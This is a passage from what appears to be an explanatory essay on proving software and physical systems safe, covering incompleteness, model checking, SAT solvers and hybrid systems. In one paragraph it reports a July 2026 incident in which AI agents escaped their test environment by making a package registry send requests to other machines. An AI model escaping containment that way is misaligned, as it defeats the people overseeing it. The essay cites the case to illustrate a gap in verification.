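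A real tank starts at step 0 and advances one step at a time, so it never reaches step c, and no attacker can exploit an overflow there. The proof is missing only because the axioms don't exclude numbers like c.

### Two meanings of "complete"

Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem* shows that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted in it. This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, which shows that everything that follows from the axioms has a proof. Neither the open sentence nor its negation follows from the axioms, because the sentence is true in some of their models and false in others, like the sentence about something lying between a and b.

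A sentence that one system can't prove may have a proof in another, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against the common misreading that the theorem shows some truths to be unprovable in an absolute sense. Lean, for example, proves the same statements about whether a program stops as ZFC with extra axioms saying, for each number n, that n inaccessible cardinals exist. The axiom for n = 1 is enough to prove that ZFC is consistent, so an engineer could prove in Lean that the 215-state machine never stops. Lean has its own limit, since it can't prove that a search for a contradiction in Lean never succeeds. The wiki also lists a 493-state machine for ZFC plus a much stronger axiom about large sets, and Lean can't prove that this one never stops either.

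Some useful theories are too weak for the incompleteness theorem to apply. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication prove or disprove every sentence in their language, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for real numbers with both operations. Questions about a single step of the tank, such as whether it can take the level from below 94 to above 96, involve only adding and comparing whole numbers, so Presburger's axioms are enough to answer them all.

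### A safe program for every checker

For any sound checker, not just one based on ZFC, Pérez-Acle builds a safe program that the checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety, so it has to refer to its own text, and a few lines of code show how it can.

Let V be a checker that takes a program p and a proposed certificate c, always finishes, and answers "yes" or "no". Certificates are texts, so we can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let the tank's ordinary controller run the pump while the extra computer runs the program q:

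```
F(x):
    y = the program "run x on the text of x"
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        if V(y, c) = yes: switch the pump on and leave it on

q:  run F on the text of F
```

When q runs, x is the text of F, so y is the program "run F on the text of F", which is q. This gives q access to its own text.

If V accepted a certificate for q, the loop would reach that certificate and q would jam the pump on, making q unsafe. So if V is sound, it accepts no certificate for q, the loop never touches the pump, and q is safe.

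*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine that looks for a ZFC proof that it never stops, and stops if it finds one. This is the case in which V checks proofs in ZFC.

The argument above proves that q is safe, which ZFC cannot do, by assuming that V is sound. When V checks ZFC proofs, assuming that ZFC is consistent is enough. If ZFC proved that q was safe, q would find the proof and jam the pump on. ZFC could also prove that this happens, by following q's steps, and would therefore contradict itself.

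So if ZFC is consistent, q is safe. ZFC can prove this conditional statement, though the formal proof is intricate. If ZFC could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that q is safe, and we have just seen that a consistent ZFC can't do that. A consistent ZFC therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

### What finiteness adds

The examples so far need unlimited memory, which Tegmark and Omohundro's premise excludes. A computer with limited memory and finitely many possible inputs at each step has finitely many states. If it is safe, it can in principle be proved safe by listing all the states it can reach, checking that every step from a listed state leads to a listed state, and checking that no listed state is bad.

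The list for the original tank has 102 entries, covering levels 0 to 93 with the pump on and 89 to 96 with the pump off. ZFC can prove by induction that every run stays within the list at every step. This theorem holds in every model of ZFC, so no model contains an overflow, even at a non-standard step.

Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right that if a finite system has no safety proof, it has a flaw. The list is already a proof, so they don't need the completeness theorem. The tank whose computer searches for a contradiction in ZFC isn't a counterexample either, because a real computer would eventually run out of memory. The tank's safety would depend on what the programmers told the computer to do when that happened.

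If every safe finite system has a proof, then requiring that a proof exists is the same as requiring that the system is safe. But engineers need a proof they can find and check, and a safe finite system may not have one. The list of states can have 2^n entries for a machine with n bits of memory. For a real computer, that is too many to check, and there may be no proof short enough to use.

A small change to q shows how long the shortest proof of safety can be. Let r be a program that works like q with the ZFC proof checker, but stops after trying all proofs of up to a trillion symbols, about as much text as an ordinary disk holds. If ZFC had a proof that short that r is safe, r would find it and jam the pump on, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, r is safe, and every ZFC proof of its safety is longer than a trillion symbols. Such a proof exists, because a complete record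 of r's search is one. A trillion symbols is about a thousand times the length of the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if a line has about 60 characters. Anyone willing to assume that ZFC is consistent can use the short argument above instead.

Nobody knows how often proofs have to be this long. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a time limit and asks whether short, quickly checked certificates can always settle whether a program misbehaves before the limit. If they can, every problem solvable in exponential time has such certificates. Complexity theorists don't know whether that is true. Length alone is less of an obstacle for machines than for people. Omohundro mentions a tool that took seven and a half hours to verify a division circuit, and points out that a proof's validity doesn't depend on its size or how long it took to find.

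Even where a usable proof exists, people may not have found it yet. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the controller that searches for a counterexample to it is safe, even though nobody has proved this. Failing to find a proof is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than the absence of any proof would be.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone writing down or checking a proof. They object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and other evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This seems a better argument than the one from Gödel, and it doesn't need any theorem about completeness. The argument is weaker on whether the model matches the world, because people must rely on such evidence there even with a proof.

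In a 2024 comment, Omohundro left out the premise about finite computers and wrote that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees "a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds for a system". This is false without the premise, as the tank that looks for a contradiction in ZFC shows. Omohundro also wrote that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, which is a plausible claim about engineering. If a complex system is safe, it's probably because someone designed it to be, and the designer should be able to say why.

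Omohundro also gave a reason to expect that such explanations have formal proofs of reasonable length. Formal proofs in current systems seem to be between 4 and 10 times as long as the informal arguments they formalise, a ratio called the de Bruijn factor. If a programmer has a correct argument that some code is safe, a formal proof should therefore take only a few times more work. But the ratio compares formal proofs with written arguments, and few programmers have written theirs out.

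### Is a proved system safe?

We can trust a ZFC proof that the tank's level never exceeds 100 as long as ZFC is consistent, and the same holds for other safety statements. The axioms of ZFC don't have to be true, so someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still accept the conclusion.

Kang and Kim explain why a consistent ZFC can't prove an unsafe model safe. Suppose ZFC proves that the tank is safe but the model has a run that reaches 101 litres at step 34. Someone could write down the states from step 0 to step 34, and ZFC could prove by simple arithmetic that each step follows the rules and that the last level is 101. ZFC would then prove both that the tank is safe and that it isn't. So if ZFC is consistent, the run doesn't exist. The same reasoning works for any program whose steps a machine can check.

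A consistent theory proves only true safety statements, even if some of its axioms are false. One example is ZFC together with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". As noted earlier, this theory is consistent if ZFC is. In that case, it wrongly proves that the program M, which looks for a contradiction in ZFC, eventually stops. But any safety statement it proves about a program is still true, because a false one would make the theory inconsistent.

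If a theory proves that something will eventually happen, the theory's consistency doesn't guarantee that it will. A consistent theory can prove that a program stops when it doesn't, because in the theory's models the program may stop after a non-standard number of steps. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) notes that some have argued this is a real possibility even for ZFC. An engineer who proves that every driver eventually gets a green light therefore assumes a little more about the theory than one who proves that two lights are never green together.

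By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A stronger theory can prove it, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory, and so on. Kang and Kim think proofs are still worthwhile, because without them people have to trust a new unproved statement for each program. With proofs, they trust only that ZFC is consistent, an assumption that every proof in ZFC shares and that logicians have studied for a century. Many proofs need less. A proof about the tank needs only addition, comparison and induction, so it would still hold if ZFC's axioms about very large sets turned out to be contradictory.

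People sometimes add axioms that are less secure. Omohundro gives the example of cryptographers, who assume that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. If such an assumption turns out to be false, the guarantees that depend on it may fail. Omohundro therefore recommends using as few unproved assumptions as possible and, like the cryptographers, choosing standard ones that many people can test in different settings.

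### What a proof still depends on

Kang and Kim list four conditions for a safety proof to guarantee that a deployed system is safe. The water tank could overflow despite its proof if any of them failed:

| What has to hold | How the proved tank could still overflow |
| --- | --- |
| The checker accepts only genuine proofs | A bug lets the checker accept a file that contains no valid proof |
| The axioms are consistent | Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that this tank is safe |
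| The definitions say what people mean | Someone typed 1,000 for 100 in the definition of `Safe` |
| The model matches the deployed system | The real sensor sticks at 50 |

Even a perfect checker will accept a proof of a false statement if the axioms are inconsistent. Bugs in a checker can also let it accept a false statement when nothing is wrong with the axioms, as has happened with Lean's kernel. Passing any number of tests doesn't establish that a checker never accepts a bad proof, just as it doesn't establish that a tank never overflows. Kang and Kim suggest rechecking the proof with an independent checker, proving the checker correct in another system, or keeping the checker small enough for people to read.

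No proof can show that a definition captures what people meant, so someone has to read the definition. Mathematicians have the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's catalogue of formalised mathematics included a theorem about the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis. The catalogue listed the review status of its formalisations as unchecked. Lean had accepted the theorem's proof, but someone still had to confirm that the formal statement was the one number theorists care about.

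Mathematicians share their checkers, axioms and definitions, so they don't need to re-examine them for each theorem. But the match between model and system has to be checked for each deployed system, and attackers look for places where it fails. In the July 2026 incident, the environment that held OpenAI's agents contained a package registry, a service for downloading software. Its testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but on the real servers the agents could also make it send requests to other machines. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the environment as its testers understood it would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

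## Real computers are finite, so why not check every state?

A computer with m bits of memory, counting its registers and disk, has at most 2^m states, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible patterns. Without input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps and then repeat itself. With input, we can still check whether it can reach a bad state by listing the reachable states, as in the previous section, so Turing's theorem doesn't apply.

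Checking every state seldom helps, because a computer with m bits of memory can have 2^m states. With 266 bits, about 33 bytes, there are already more possible states than atoms in the observable universe. For a gigabyte, the number of states has 2.4 billion digits.

### Ten tanks

The water tank has 102 reachable states if a state is a level and a pump setting. If a state is instead the current and previous levels, there are up to 97 × 97 = 9,409 states, since each level is between 0 and 96. A computer can go through either list in a fraction of a second.

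Ten such tanks side by side have 9,409^10 combinations of pairs, about 5 × 10^39. At a billion combinations a second, checking them would take about 10^23 years. With the smaller set of 102 states per tank, there are 102^10 combinations, about 10^20, which would still take nearly 4,000 years. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*, because each added part multiplies the number of states.

If the ten tanks are independent, ten separate searches covering 1,020 states in total are enough. The combinations matter when the tanks affect each other, for example if a single controller must never run more than three pumps at once. The number of combinations is a serious problem for software that runs many tasks at the same time, because its state includes how far each task has got.

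### Model checking

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed *model checking*, the automatic search of a transition system for violations of a property. In its simplest form, a model checker lists the initial states, adds their successors, then adds the successors of those, and so on. For the tank, the list grows for 33 steps and the 34th adds nothing, so the list is complete. If the checker finds a bad state, it outputs the run that led there, called a *counterexample*, which an engineer can replay to find the mistake.

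In 2015, Amazon engineers described using this method on the design of DynamoDB, the company's database service. They ran the checker on ten machines with eight processor cores each, and it found a way to lose data that reviews and testing had missed. The bug appeared only when failures and recoveries happened in a particular order, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps. The engineers checked a written model of the design, so the checker could not find mistakes that programmers made when turning the design into code.

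Symbolic model checking avoids listing states one at a time by using a formula to represent a whole set of them. The 102 states of the tank are those in which

(the pump is on and the level is at most 93) or (the pump is off and the level is from 89 to 96)

For ten tanks, ten copies of this condition joined by "and" describe all 10^20 combinations. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states and repeatedly extends it to include their successors, until the set stops growing. In 1990 Clarke and colleagues used this method on a simple pipelined circuit with about 5 × 10^20 states. They stored the formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, a compressed form of a truth table. The compression works well for many circuits, but Randal Bryant proved that for multiplication the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the variables.

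*Bounded model checking* looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, k. The checker writes out k + 1 copies of the state and joins them into one formula:

I(s₀) and R(s₀, s₁) and … and R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (Bad(s₀) or … or Bad(sₖ))

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state and Bad(s) means that s is a bad one. A program called a *SAT solver* then searches for values of yes-or-no variables that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run to a bad state. When the tank's sensor is stuck at 50, the pump never stops. The solver finds no overflow with k = 33, because 33 full rises reach only 99 litres, but it finds one with k = 34. The formula for k = 34 has 35 states of 8 bits each, or 280 variables, plus some for the arithmetic.

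No solver tries all 2^280 combinations. A modern one sets a variable, works out what follows, and continues until it reaches a contradiction. It then traces the contradiction to the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. This is called *clause learning*.

A search that finds no bad state within k steps can still miss one at step k + 1, unless k is large enough to reach every reachable state. Kang and Kim note that a search that finds nothing gives a correct "no" if people can compute a bound on how many steps it needs. For the working tank, 33 steps are enough. The same bound works for ten tanks side by side, because a tank that needs fewer steps can wait at 0 litres before it starts to fill. So 34 copies of an 80-bit state, or 2,720 variables, cover all 10^20 combinations. For most real designs, nobody knows a bound this small.

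Another method starts with a coarse over-approximation and refines it only where necessary. For the tank, it could group the levels into low (0–90), middle (91–100) and high (above 100), and allow a move from one group to another if the real tank can move from some level in the first to some level in the second. In this model the tank can go from low to middle with the pump on, and then to high. The checker tests this counterexample against the real rules and finds that it is impossible, because the move to high needs a level of at least 98 with the pump on, but a tank coming from low can have reached at most 93. It then splits the middle group into 91–93 and 94–100. The search now reaches only five combinations of group and pump setting, none of them high, so the tank is safe.

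Clarke and colleagues published this loop in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Microsoft used the same idea to check that Windows device drivers follow the kernel's rules, such as not taking a lock twice. When the variables can grow without limit, the splitting may go on forever, and if the method is sound, this must happen for some programs.

### How bad can it get?

A chip design consists of m bits of memory and logic gates that compute the next state from the current state and the inputs. Deciding whether such a circuit can reach a bad state is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, and "complete" means that every problem in the class translates efficiently into this one.

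A search through 2^m states can be done with very little memory. To check whether state s can reach state t within 2^m steps, the procedure tries every possible halfway state u and checks whether s can reach u and u can reach t, each within half as many steps. After m halvings, only single steps are left, which it can check directly from the circuit's gates. It stores only a few states for each halving, so it needs about m² bits in all, or a few kilobytes for a circuit with 100 bits of memory. However, it takes far longer than an ordinary search because it recomputes the same answers many times.

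Complexity theorists expect that no method can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for checking every circuit could therefore exist, though this is unlikely.

### A time limit makes safety decidable but not cheap

For programs with a time limit, Pérez-Acle gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Many systems have such limits. For example, Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, gives each transaction a computation budget and stops it when the budget runs out. Suppose a program may run for T steps, and we want to know whether it performs a forbidden operation in that time. We can always find out by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where it can do no harm. The lower bound limits how much sooner a checker could answer by reading the code.

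Let D be a checker that is always right, and let the forbidden operation be the command that jams the tank's pump on. Using the trick from the previous section, we can write a program d that has access to its own text:

```
d:  run D on the text of d with the limit T
    if D answered "safe":    jam the pump on
    if D answered "unsafe":  stop
```

If D answers "unsafe", d stops without touching the pump, so D is wrong. If D answers "safe" early enough, d jams the pump on within T steps, so D is also wrong. D can be right only by answering "safe" so late that d runs out of time before it can act. So D must spend at least a fixed fraction of T steps on d. The fraction can be less than one because d runs D somewhat more slowly than D runs by itself.

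The program d is short because it contains only a fixed amount of text and the number T, and a trillion takes 40 bits to write. A checker whose running time grew only modestly with the length of the program and the number of digits in T would therefore be wrong about some program.

Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for eight checkers, with limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for all T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. A checker that simulated half the limit took T/2 + 1 steps, and the program written against it performed the forbidden operation two steps later. That checker was wrong at all eight limits, as were the checkers that looked for the forbidden operation in the program's text, flipped a coin, or judged by the program's length.

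A check that is faster than running the program must therefore sometimes abstain or err. If it abstains, it may fail to accept many safe models. Pérez-Acle went through every possible model with three, four and five states and accepted only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. This check never accepted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it accepted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five.

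The same argument gives a minimum for a checker's memory. Suppose a checker is right about every program that fits in m bits. If the checker needed much less than m bits, a program could run the checker on its own code, do the opposite of the checker's result, and still fit in m bits. The checker would then be wrong about that program. So a checker for every program that fits on a laptop needs at least about as much memory as the laptop has.

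None of this makes the tank's controller harder to check, because one short argument shows that the level never exceeds 96, whatever the time limit.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Bounded model checking depends on SAT solvers, so its worst case depends on how hard SAT is. Theorists usually study *3-SAT*, in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Trying all values of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n, and by 2026 the best method took about 1.307^n. For 100 variables, trying all values takes about 10^30 steps, while the best method takes about 4 × 10^11.

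In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this progress has a limit. Under their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), there is some constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time, so the base of the exponential cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume ETH.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof by one of their AI models that the hypothesis is false. Both proofs give an algorithm with a running time of

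2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to 0 as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, but the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97 for a million variables, which is hardly better than trying everything. It falls to about 0.13 at 2^10,000 variables.

Two researchers calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithms help. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the faster of OpenAI's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with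 as many clauses as variables, it becomes faster at about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is 2^(8.6 billion) variables, even after the improvements.

Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would therefore need a new idea, not just better constants.

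So practical solvers have gained nothing from the refutation, and both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run. Impagliazzo told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost all people. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, also called the refutation a theoretical result for now, but thought it opened the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas.

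Most lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to this conjecture and shows that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent is smaller than n but larger than n^0.99 or n^0.999 once n is large enough. The change makes little difference to checking large systems, since n^0.99 is still about 9,120 for 10,000 variables. It is still unknown whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which would mean that P = NP.

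Even a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not make every circuit easy to check. It would quickly determine whether a violation occurs within k steps, as long as k is small enough that the formula can be written out. But a circuit with m bits of memory may take up to 2^m steps to reach its first bad state, and the formula for that many steps is exponentially long.

### Why solvers do better than the theory suggests

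Engineers use SAT solvers even though the solvers take exponential time in the worst case. Solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables that come from chip designs and software, but they fail on some tiny ones. For example, the claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes is obviously false. It can be written as a formula with 420 variables, one for each pairing of pigeon and hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting such formulas by *resolution*, which combines two clauses to get a third, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. Clause learning amounts to resolution, so a solver that relies on it alone gets stuck.

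Solvers can also miss short proofs that do exist. According to *An Exponential Separation Between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026), clause-learning solvers that use some common fixed rules for choosing the next variable can't always find short resolution proofs, whether or not P = NP.

The size of a formula and the number of states are therefore poor guides to how hard a problem is. It seems to help that engineers build systems from parts that interact in limited ways, and that they usually have a reason to think the design works. For the tank, the reason is that the pump stops soon after the level passes 90. This reason is just as short for a tank of a million litres, although the list of states would be about 10,000 times as long.

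None of this guarantees that a solver will finish on a particular design. Engineers find out by running the solver, and if it takes too long, they can simplify the design or split the problem into parts.

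## Does undecidability return when the system is physical?

The ten tanks had finitely many states because every level was a whole number of litres. Real water can also stand at 92.4 litres, or at any level between whole numbers, so even one tank has infinitely many states, and a search through them might never end. Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But a real number has infinitely many digits, so in a mathematical model the exact water level in a tank could store as much as the tape of a Turing machine.

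### Modes and rates

A *hybrid system* has a finite number of modes. In each mode, a differential equation or a range of permitted rates governs how the system's quantities change. Conditions on those quantities determine when the system can jump to another mode, and a jump can reset a quantity to a new value. The tank has two modes, and its level rises at 0 to 3 litres a second when the pump is on and falls at 0 to 2 when the pump is off.

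In the continuous-time version, the controller makes a decision once a second. It uses a reading that is one second old, switches the pump on if that reading was at most 90 litres and off otherwise, and leaves the pump alone until the next decision. The tank starts empty with the pump on.

The level never exceeds 96 litres, as before. While the pump is running, the reading that switched it on is at most two seconds old, and the level can't have risen by more than 6 litres since then. While the pump is off, the level doesn't rise. (A controller that followed the one-second-old reading continuously would keep the level to 93.)

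A hybrid system is safe if no run leads from an initial state to a bad one, so checking safety means solving a *reachability* problem. In *Hybrid Automata*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced a standard mathematical form for these systems and reported that reachability is undecidable even for very restricted classes. They also gave two procedures for proving safety when every quantity changes at a constant rate, but neither is guaranteed to finish.

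### Where the boundary lies

In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues looked for the boundary between decidable and undecidable classes of these systems. They studied systems like the tank, in which each mode limits each rate to a fixed interval.

Reachability is decidable for these systems under two restrictions. The system must never compare two quantities that have different ranges of rates, and it must reset a quantity to some value in a fixed interval whenever that quantity's range of rates changes. The decision procedure translates such a system into one that has only clocks, which all advance at 1 unit a second. If a system compares its clocks only with whole numbers, its future depends only on the whole part of each clock and the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole numbers, so there are finitely many cases to check. The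 problem is in PSPACE, like reachability for circuits.

The tank breaks the second restriction. When the pump switches off, the range of rates changes from [0, 3] to [−2, 0], but the water level is not reset. In the journal version of the paper, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that reachability becomes undecidable if just one quantity can change speed without a reset, whatever its two speeds are, even if all the other quantities are clocks.

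Their proof makes a hybrid system imitate a *two-counter machine*, a program with two whole-number counters that it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 and compare with 0. Such machines can compute anything that a computer can, so no procedure decides whether they stop. The hybrid system works in rounds of, say, four seconds, and a clock that reaches 4 goes back to 0, so that it ends each round where it began. A clock reading of 2 at the start of a round stands for a counter value of 0, a reading of 1 stands for 1, ½ for 2, ¼ for 3, and so on. To subtract 1 from the counter, the system has to double the clock reading. It does this with a quantity z that can run at speed 2 or speed 1. For example, to go from 3 to 2:

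1. The clock starts the round at ¼, reaches 4 after 3¾ seconds and goes back to 0. At that moment z starts from 0 at speed 2. At the end of the round the clock is at ¼ again and z is at ½.
2. In the next round z runs at speed 1. It reaches 4 after 3½ seconds, and at that moment the system resets the clock to 0. At the end of the round the clock is at ½.

Using the slow speed before the fast one halves the reading, which adds 1 to the counter. Five clocks and z are enough to simulate any two-counter machine, and the hybrid system reaches a particular mode if and only if the machine halts.

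Every quantity in this construction stays within a small fixed range. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, the counters rely on the real numbers being dense, not on their being unbounded. This reliance on density also makes the construction physically impossible. If z were an amount of water in litres, a counter value of 90 would require the system to handle less than one molecule.

A time limit doesn't always restore decidability either. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that, without the reset rule, reachability within a time limit is decidable if no quantity ever decreases, but undecidable if some rates are positive and others negative. In an exact model, infinitely many jumps can fit into one second if each takes half as long as the one before.

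These theorems are about classes of systems, so they don't prevent the two-line argument about the tank. An engineer with a harder system can replace it with an over-approximation from a decidable class. For instance, a model of the tank could divide the water levels into bands and let the level jump anywhere within its current band whenever the pump switches. This model satisfies the reset rule and still includes everything the real tank does, but it gives a looser bound.

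### Arithmetic with and without sine

Proofs about hybrid systems usually reduce to statements about real numbers, such as "if x is at most 90 and r is at most 3, then x + 2r is at most 96". Tarski's result on real arithmetic, mentioned earlier, covers every statement that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "for every" and "there is". His procedure removes the quantified variables one at a time. For example, it replaces "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent statement "b² − 4c is at least 0", which doesn't mention x. Once every variable is gone, only a calculation with particular numbers is left.

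The same language is undecidable for whole numbers. It is decidable for real numbers because no formula that uses only addition and multiplication can pick out the whole numbers among them. Adding sine makes this possible, since sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is a whole number, and π can be defined as the only number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0. A formula with sine can therefore state that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure can decide this for every equation.

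The exponential function is a milder case. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials of complex numbers, is true. Engineers often need both functions, using sine to describe rotation and exponentials to describe cooling objects and discharging capacitors.

Even without them, Tarski's result is of limited practical use. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* that removing quantifiers can take doubly exponential time, even for formulas without multiplication.

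### A material that runs a program

Undecidability also occurs in the physics of materials. A material's *spectral gap* is the difference in energy between its ground state, which has the lowest energy, and the next state up. This gap largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no general procedure can determine, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material has a gap.

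They consider particles on a square grid of L by L sites. Each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, so three small matrices describe the whole material. For every whole number n, they construct a rule for which the gap depends on whether a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, stops on input n. If the machine stops, the gap is at least 1 on every large enough grid. If it runs forever, there is no gap in the limit of an infinite grid.

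The ground state of this material contains a record of the machine's run. The binary digits of one number in the interaction rule encode the input n. A non-repeating pattern of tiles marks out squares of ever larger sizes on the grid, and in each square the machine runs for as long as the square has room. Wherever the machine stops, it adds a little energy. The number of squares large enough for the machine to stop in grows with the area of the grid, so if the machine ever stops, the extra energy grows without limit. Cubitt and colleagues then combine this material with another, gapless one so that the extra energy opens a gap.

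The infinite grid represents a piece of material with perhaps 10^23 atoms. Physicists take the limit because only there are materials with and without a gap sharply distinct. For any fixed L, the energies are the eigenvalues of one finite matrix, and a computer could in principle calculate them to any desired accuracy. The theorem still matters in practice because it shows that small samples can mislead. If the machine stops only after a very long run, a grid too small to hold that run gives no sign of the gap.

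As with programs, individual cases can still have proofs. Physicists have proved that some well-known chains of particles have a gap and that others don't. The undecidable cases may also be unstable, a question that *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) examines for chains.

### Safe, or nearly unsafe

Encoding counters in clock readings or a program in digits requires infinite precision, which no physical system has. Gao and colleagues therefore choose a small positive number δ and ask for a procedure that answers either that a statement is true or that it becomes false when tightened by δ, as in replacing "x > 0" with "x > δ". For a safety statement, the answers amount to "safe" and "some disturbance of about this size would make it unsafe". If a system is only just safe, both answers are correct, and the procedure may give either.

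They proved that one procedure can always give such an answer, provided that every variable in the statement ranges over a bounded interval. The statement may use any function that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, including sine, exponentials and the solutions of most differential equations that engineers use. These functions are continuous, so over a bounded interval one can calculate how closely to sample them to keep their values from changing by more than δ between sample points. That leaves finitely many points to check. If the variables aren't bounded, or if the answer must be exact, the problem is undecidable again.

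Suppose an engineer asks whether the tank stays at or below 100 litres for its first ten minutes, with δ = 0.01. The level never exceeds 96, so it also stays within the tightened limit of 99.99, and the only correct answer is "safe". If the pump could deliver 5 litres a second, the highest level would be exactly 100. The tank would be safe but the tightened statement would be false, so the procedure could correctly report either fact. The second answer would do little harm, since nobody should build a tank that overflows if the pump runs slightly faster than planned.

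Disturbances also destroy the memory of the hybrid system that simulates a counter machine. With δ = 0.001, the clock readings for all counter values of 11 or more are within δ of 0, and therefore within δ of each other.

The computation required is comparable to that of checking circuits. For bounded statements about differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For statements that use sine and exponentials and only assert that numbers meeting certain conditions exist, it is NP-complete, like SAT. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver that works on these principles and outputs proofs that a proof assistant can check.

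### Proving without solving

A bounded statement about the tank covers only a fixed period, such as ten minutes or ten years. To prove a statement for all time, an engineer can look for a quantity whose rate of change always has the right sign. The energy of the weight on a spring was one example, since its rate of change was 0.

André Platzer built this kind of reasoning into *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for hybrid systems. It describes a system as a program that repeats a control step and a stretch of continuous motion any number of times. The proof assistant KeYmaera X implements the logic.

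For the tank, let x be the level, c the time since the last decision, and m the level at the last decision, which the controller will use for the next one. Three claims hold at all times:

- x is at most m + 3c.
- If the pump is on, x is at most 93 + 3c.
- If the pump is off, x is at most 96.

The level changes at the rate x′. Between decisions, m + 3c − x and 93 + 3c − x both change at the rate 3 − x′. Since x′ is at most 3, this rate is never negative, so neither difference can fall below 0. While the pump is off, 96 − x changes at the rate −x′, which isn't negative either.

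At a decision, c has reached 1 and goes back to 0. If the decision is to have the pump on, m was at most 90, so the level is at most 93 by the first claim, as the second claim requires. If the decision is to have it off, the level is at most 96 by whichever of the last two claims applied until then. Finally, the controller sets m to the current level, which makes the first claim true again. Since c never exceeds 1, the level never exceeds 96.

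This proof does not require solving a differential equation. It holds even if the inflow depends on the pressure in the pipe in a way nobody can write down, as long as the inflow stays between 0 and 3 litres a second. Platzer uses the term *differential invariant* for a property that persists because of the sign of a rate.

A closely related tool is the *barrier certificate*. This is a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every initial state and greater than 0 in every bad state. Whenever B equals 0, its rate of change must be negative, so no run that starts in an initial state can reach a bad one. A rate of 0 would not be enough. For example, if x grows by 1 unit a second and B is x³, then B changes at the rate 3x², which is 0 when x is 0, but B still passes through 0 and becomes positive.

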